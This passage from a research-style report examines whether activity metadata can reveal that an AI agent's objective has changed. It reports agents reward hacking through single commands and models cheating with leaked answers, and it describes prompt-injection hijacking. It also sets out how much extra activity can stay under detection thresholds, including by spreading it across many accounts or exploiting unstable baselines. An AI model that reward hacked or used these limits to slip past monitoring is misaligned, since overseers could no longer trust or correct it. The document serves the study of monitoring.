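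The result is weak evidence that upvotes caused the drift. Like the study's measure of posting after the peak, it has no comparison group and treats the reward as arriving when the post was published. Similarity to the persona also fell as agents spent more time on the forum. Among agents active for at least a week, the average for everything they had written fell from 0.509 after one day to 0.476 after seven. Posts after the peak come later, so they would tend to be less similar to the persona even if votes had no effect. The two declines are hard to compare in size because the analyses seem to use different scales. Alongside the seven-day figures, the study reports a median similarity of 0.49 for randomly paired texts and personas, which is higher than both averages for real pairs in the upvote analysis.

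Some of the drift may have been visible in metadata. The comparison apparently includes token-minting posts, which made up 57.2% of the dataset and have little to do with an agent's persona. An agent that switched from conversation to minting would have drifted sharply, and its posts would have become much shorter.

### Hijacked agents as a test

An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The agent then works toward the attacker's objective, so hijacking experiments give some idea of how well an observer who sees only activity metadata can detect a new objective.

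*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested detectors trained on records of agents' tool calls. Detectors given only the tool's name, a short code calculated from its inputs and the length of its response had an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same type of detector reached 0.917 when it also had the text of the inputs and responses, and another type reached 0.975. Most of the attacks changed what the agent sent or received, such as a file path, and left the pattern of calls mostly unchanged. The detectors had no timestamps, but timing would probably not have revealed a different file path.

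*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports tests of detectors that don't use content. They had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.94 on one set of artificially generated records, but did no better than chance (0.47 to 0.52) on records from a second source. The detectors had relied heavily on the size of the tools' results, which differed between normal and hijacked runs probably because of how the first set was made. An attacker can influence that size, and when the researchers altered it, one detector's success rate fell from 77% to 3%.

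Even on the first set, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one if only 2% of runs were hijacked.

A new objective may also affect only a few actions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 runs in which research agents reward hacked, meaning they earned a reward through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. The median run had 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands was one. The researchers inserted the hacks into 128 of these runs, so the median of one partly reflects their choices. Still, a change of one command in 264 is too small to stand out in a count.

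### Reasoning effort and shortcuts

Exploiting a loophole is often easier than doing the task, so a drop in effort could be a sign of reward hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a measure of effort for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records how often the answer earns the reward.

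| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that solves the problem | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Model that uses a leaked answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |

The TRACE score is the area under the curve through the five points. A high score means the model could have earned the reward with little of the reasoning it wrote. In one test on math problems, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. On programming problems, the F1 scores were about 0.6 for TRACE and less than 0.1 for the model reading the reasoning. The models being tested were small, and the researchers had planted the loopholes.

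In the same experiments, the length of a model's reasoning, which an observer with only metadata could get from token counts, changed in similar ways whether or not the model had learned to cheat. A model that already has the answer can still write a long and plausible derivation. The one exception was the smallest model, which learned to exploit a loophole in the programming task without writing any reasoning. An observer could have seen that from its token count.

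TRACE needs the reasoning text, a way to restart the model partway through it, and a way to score the answers. A later method, *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026), avoids scoring by checking how early the model's forced answers match its final answer. It separated honest from hinted reasoning well on 50 grade-school math problems, but it still needs the reasoning text.

Shortcuts can also reduce the number of actions. Suppose an agent completes five tasks a day with eight tool calls each, or 40 in total. If it finds a two-call shortcut for one task, the total falls to 34. An observer who expects a reward to make agents busier and watches only for increases would miss this. If the agent uses the saved time for more tasks, the total could return to 40, and only the average number of calls per task would stay lower.

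Longer tasks may be the most affected. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave agents chains of one to seven linked steps and found that exploits were generally more common in longer chains. The sharpest rise came at five steps. The fifth step was the first that agents could not check themselves, because the graders used hidden tests, so length alone may not explain the rise.

### How much extra activity can stay hidden

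When a new objective does add activity, statistics limits how much can go unnoticed. Suppose an agent averages 40 actions a day at purely random times and the observer knows this baseline. Over T days, the total has a standard deviation of √(40T). If the observer flags totals more than two standard deviations above the baseline, the largest excess that stays below the line is

excess per day = 2√(40T) / T = 2√(40/T)

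The table also gives the excess for two less favorable cases. In the first, the daily counts are overdispersed, with a variance ten times the mean. In the second, the baseline for the whole period is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2 actions a day.

| Length of record | Known, stable baseline | Ten times the variance | Uncertain baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4.0 a day | 12.6 a day | 5.7 a day |
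| 100 days | 1.3 a day | 4.0 a day | 4.2 a day |
| 1,000 days | 0.4 a day | 1.3 a day | 4.0 a day |

With a known baseline, the number of extra actions that can go undetected rises from 40 in 10 days to 126 in 100 days, only about three times as many in a record ten times as long. Random variation would push an excess of exactly this size over the detection threshold about half the time, so these figures are not sharp boundaries.

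Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2016) proved a general version of this limit, the square-root law, in *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels*. In their model, one person secretly adds packets to network traffic, and an observer who knows the normal rate, λ, sees only the packets' timing. If the number of extra packets in time T is at most ε√(2λT), the observer's probabilities of a false alarm and of missing the extra packets add up to at least 1 − ε, compared with 1 for blind guessing. With ε set to 0.1, the agent with 40 actions a day could add about 9 actions over 100 days, and even the best test could hardly detect them. If the number of extra packets grows faster than the square root of the total, an observer who counts packets will eventually detect them with high probability.

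The proof also shows that if all the activity, including the extra actions, is purely random, the total count contains all the evidence, so an observer can't improve on the limit by studying the intervals between actions.

Most agents don't act at purely random times. In *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (2019), Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues extended the law to streams whose intervals are independent and follow any known distribution. How much an agent can hide still depends on how much its intervals vary, so an agent that posts at nearly fixed intervals can hide almost nothing.

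A similar rule applies to steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary files such as photographs. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains that a file four times as large can hide a message only twice as long at the same risk of detection.

### Unstable baselines and multiple accounts

The last column of the table barely improves after 100 days because more data averages out daily variation but not an error in the baseline. If the observer can't tell whether a busier forum should have raised the agent's average from 40 to 44 actions a day, an excess of 4 can stay hidden for years.

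Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016) proved in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* that hidden radio signals can exceed the limit set by the square-root law when the background noise keeps changing. In their model, a jammer varies the strength of the noise at random, so the observer never knows how much to expect. A hidden signal can then keep the same strength however long the transmission lasts, so the total amount of hidden information grows in proportion to time.

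Sobers and colleagues also discuss an earlier result about noise that is unknown but steady. An observer can measure such noise during quiet periods, so the square-root limit applies again. For agents, an analyst can overcome an unknown baseline with a long enough record from before the reward, but not if the baseline keeps drifting. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) still lists an observer's uncertainty about the background among the conditions under which the limit can fail.

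Uncertainty about noise can help the hider less than some proofs suggest. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) points out that earlier studies assumed the worst possible noise level for the observer. The real level is usually less favorable to the hider, so this assumption overstates how much can stay hidden.

An operator can also spread activity over many accounts, so that each account shows only a small excess. Suppose 100 independent accounts each average 40 actions a day for 100 days. An observer who checks them one at a time could miss an excess of two standard deviations in each, which is 126 actions per account or about 12,600 altogether. Two standard deviations of the combined total are only 1,265 actions, or about 13 per account. *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* (2019) describes the same contest over images, where one side hides a message across a set of images and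 the other combines the evidence from the whole set.

Pooling works only if the observer knows which accounts belong together. If only ten of the 100 pooled accounts have changed, and each hides 126 actions, their combined excess of about 1,265 is no easier to detect in the pooled total than each account's excess was on its own. Pooling also works less well when accounts get busy at the same times. A correlation of 0.1 between the accounts' totals raises the excess that can stay hidden from 13 actions per account to 42.

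### How social bots adapted to detection

Operators of social-media bots have changed their accounts repeatedly as detection improved. Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, describe three generations of bots. The first appeared in the 2000s and the second around 2011, and the third imitated human behavior far more closely. Researchers and platforms usually designed a new detector only after finding bots that escaped the old ones.

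Cresci and colleagues tried to anticipate the next generation of Twitter bots. They recorded each account's history as a string of letters, with one letter for a tweet, another for a reply and a third for a retweet. An existing detector looked for groups of accounts that shared long identical strings, which real users rarely do. They used an algorithm to generate artificial histories that resembled those of real users as a group, and these could escape current detection methods. They also used them to identify features that could improve the detectors. The histories existed only as data, so the study doesn't show whether real bots could follow them and still achieve their operators' aims.

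Hiding an incentive shift is in one way harder than passing as a person, because the agent has to resemble its own past, while a bot can imitate any of millions of real users. If the new objective requires twice as many posts, the agent can't meet it and keep its old posting rate. It can keep that rate if the objective depends instead on what it writes or recommends.

### Longer records, pooling and secrecy

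The simplest response to hiding is to collect longer records, but this delays detection, because halving the daily excess that can stay hidden takes four times as many days. The baseline also has to stay valid throughout. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues measured, the service behind an agent's model would change about twice in 1,000 days, and each change could require a new baseline.

Pooling activity data from linked accounts detects shifts faster, but the platform has to find out who owns the accounts. If it guesses from similar timing, it may group unrelated agents and then suspect all of them because of one agent's behavior.

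A platform can also keep its measures secret, since operators can't easily adapt to a test they don't know about. Secrecy can't lower the square-root limit, which already assumes the best possible test, but it can keep operators from getting close to it. However, if the measures are secret, outside researchers can't check the platform's error rates, and operators can't contest the evidence when it wrongly flags their agents.

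Developers have another reason to keep a detection measure out of training. Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores would teach a model to cheat in ways that score low, although they did not test this.

### Occasional content audits

Reading some of the content is the only one of these responses that can find a change with no effect on timing or volume. A small sample can be enough when the change affects many messages. In the headphone example, an auditor who reads 21 answers from before the commission and 21 from after it has about an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 70%. A rare action is much harder to find. If one command in a run of 264 is a hack, an auditor who reads ten commands at random has less than a 4% chance of seeing it.

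Auditors can use a language model to read whole runs. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compared a full audit with audits that start only when simple rules flag something.

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Rule-triggered, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
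| Rule-triggered, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The tuned version used less than a third of the full audit's tokens and halved the false alarms, but it missed more of the unsafe runs. If 2% of runs were unsafe, about 12% of the full audit's flags and 20% of the tuned version's would be correct. These tests covered harmful actions, but an agent that starts to favor a sponsor may do nothing an auditor would label unsafe.

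An audit trigger based on activity metadata would miss any change in behavior that the metadata doesn't show. An agent whose timing and volume never change would never set it off, so an auditor has to choose at least some runs at random.

Audits require reading the content, which an outside observer can't do and a platform may have promised not to do. Zavrak notes that detection from metadata alone may be the only option where privacy rules restrict inspection, though it is much less accurate.

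### What metadata reveals about users

Metadata also reveals private information. Besides the traffic fingerprints that identify agents, Canale and Soulis cite a study that used token lengths in encrypted traffic to reconstruct 27% of an AI assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. Another attack they cite inferred the topics of prompts to 28 models from packet sizes and timing. If an agent acts on its operator's commands, even the timestamps on a public forum may show when the operator is awake.

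Someone who recognizes a task early can also interfere with it. In a test system, Dangol built an observer that identified an agent's task from the metadata of its first few messages, then tried to take a competing action before the agent finished. It nearly always succeeded. Hiding who contacts whom, when and how often reduced the observer's success to about chance, but used extra bandwidth. A few companies could already collect this kind of metadata, since traffic to 75% of the 1,424 publicly listed agent services Dangol found passes through three hosting and network providers.

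Countering evasion makes these risks worse. Longer records preserve more of a user's habits, and pooling requires the platform to link accounts that their owner may have wanted to keep separate. A platform could reduce the exposure by storing daily totals and deleting the exact times. If an agent acts purely at random, the totals contain all the evidence of a changed rate, so the platform could detect the change just as well. But it could no longer measure synchrony between accounts, recognize a heartbeat, or check whether a reward arrived in the middle of a burst.
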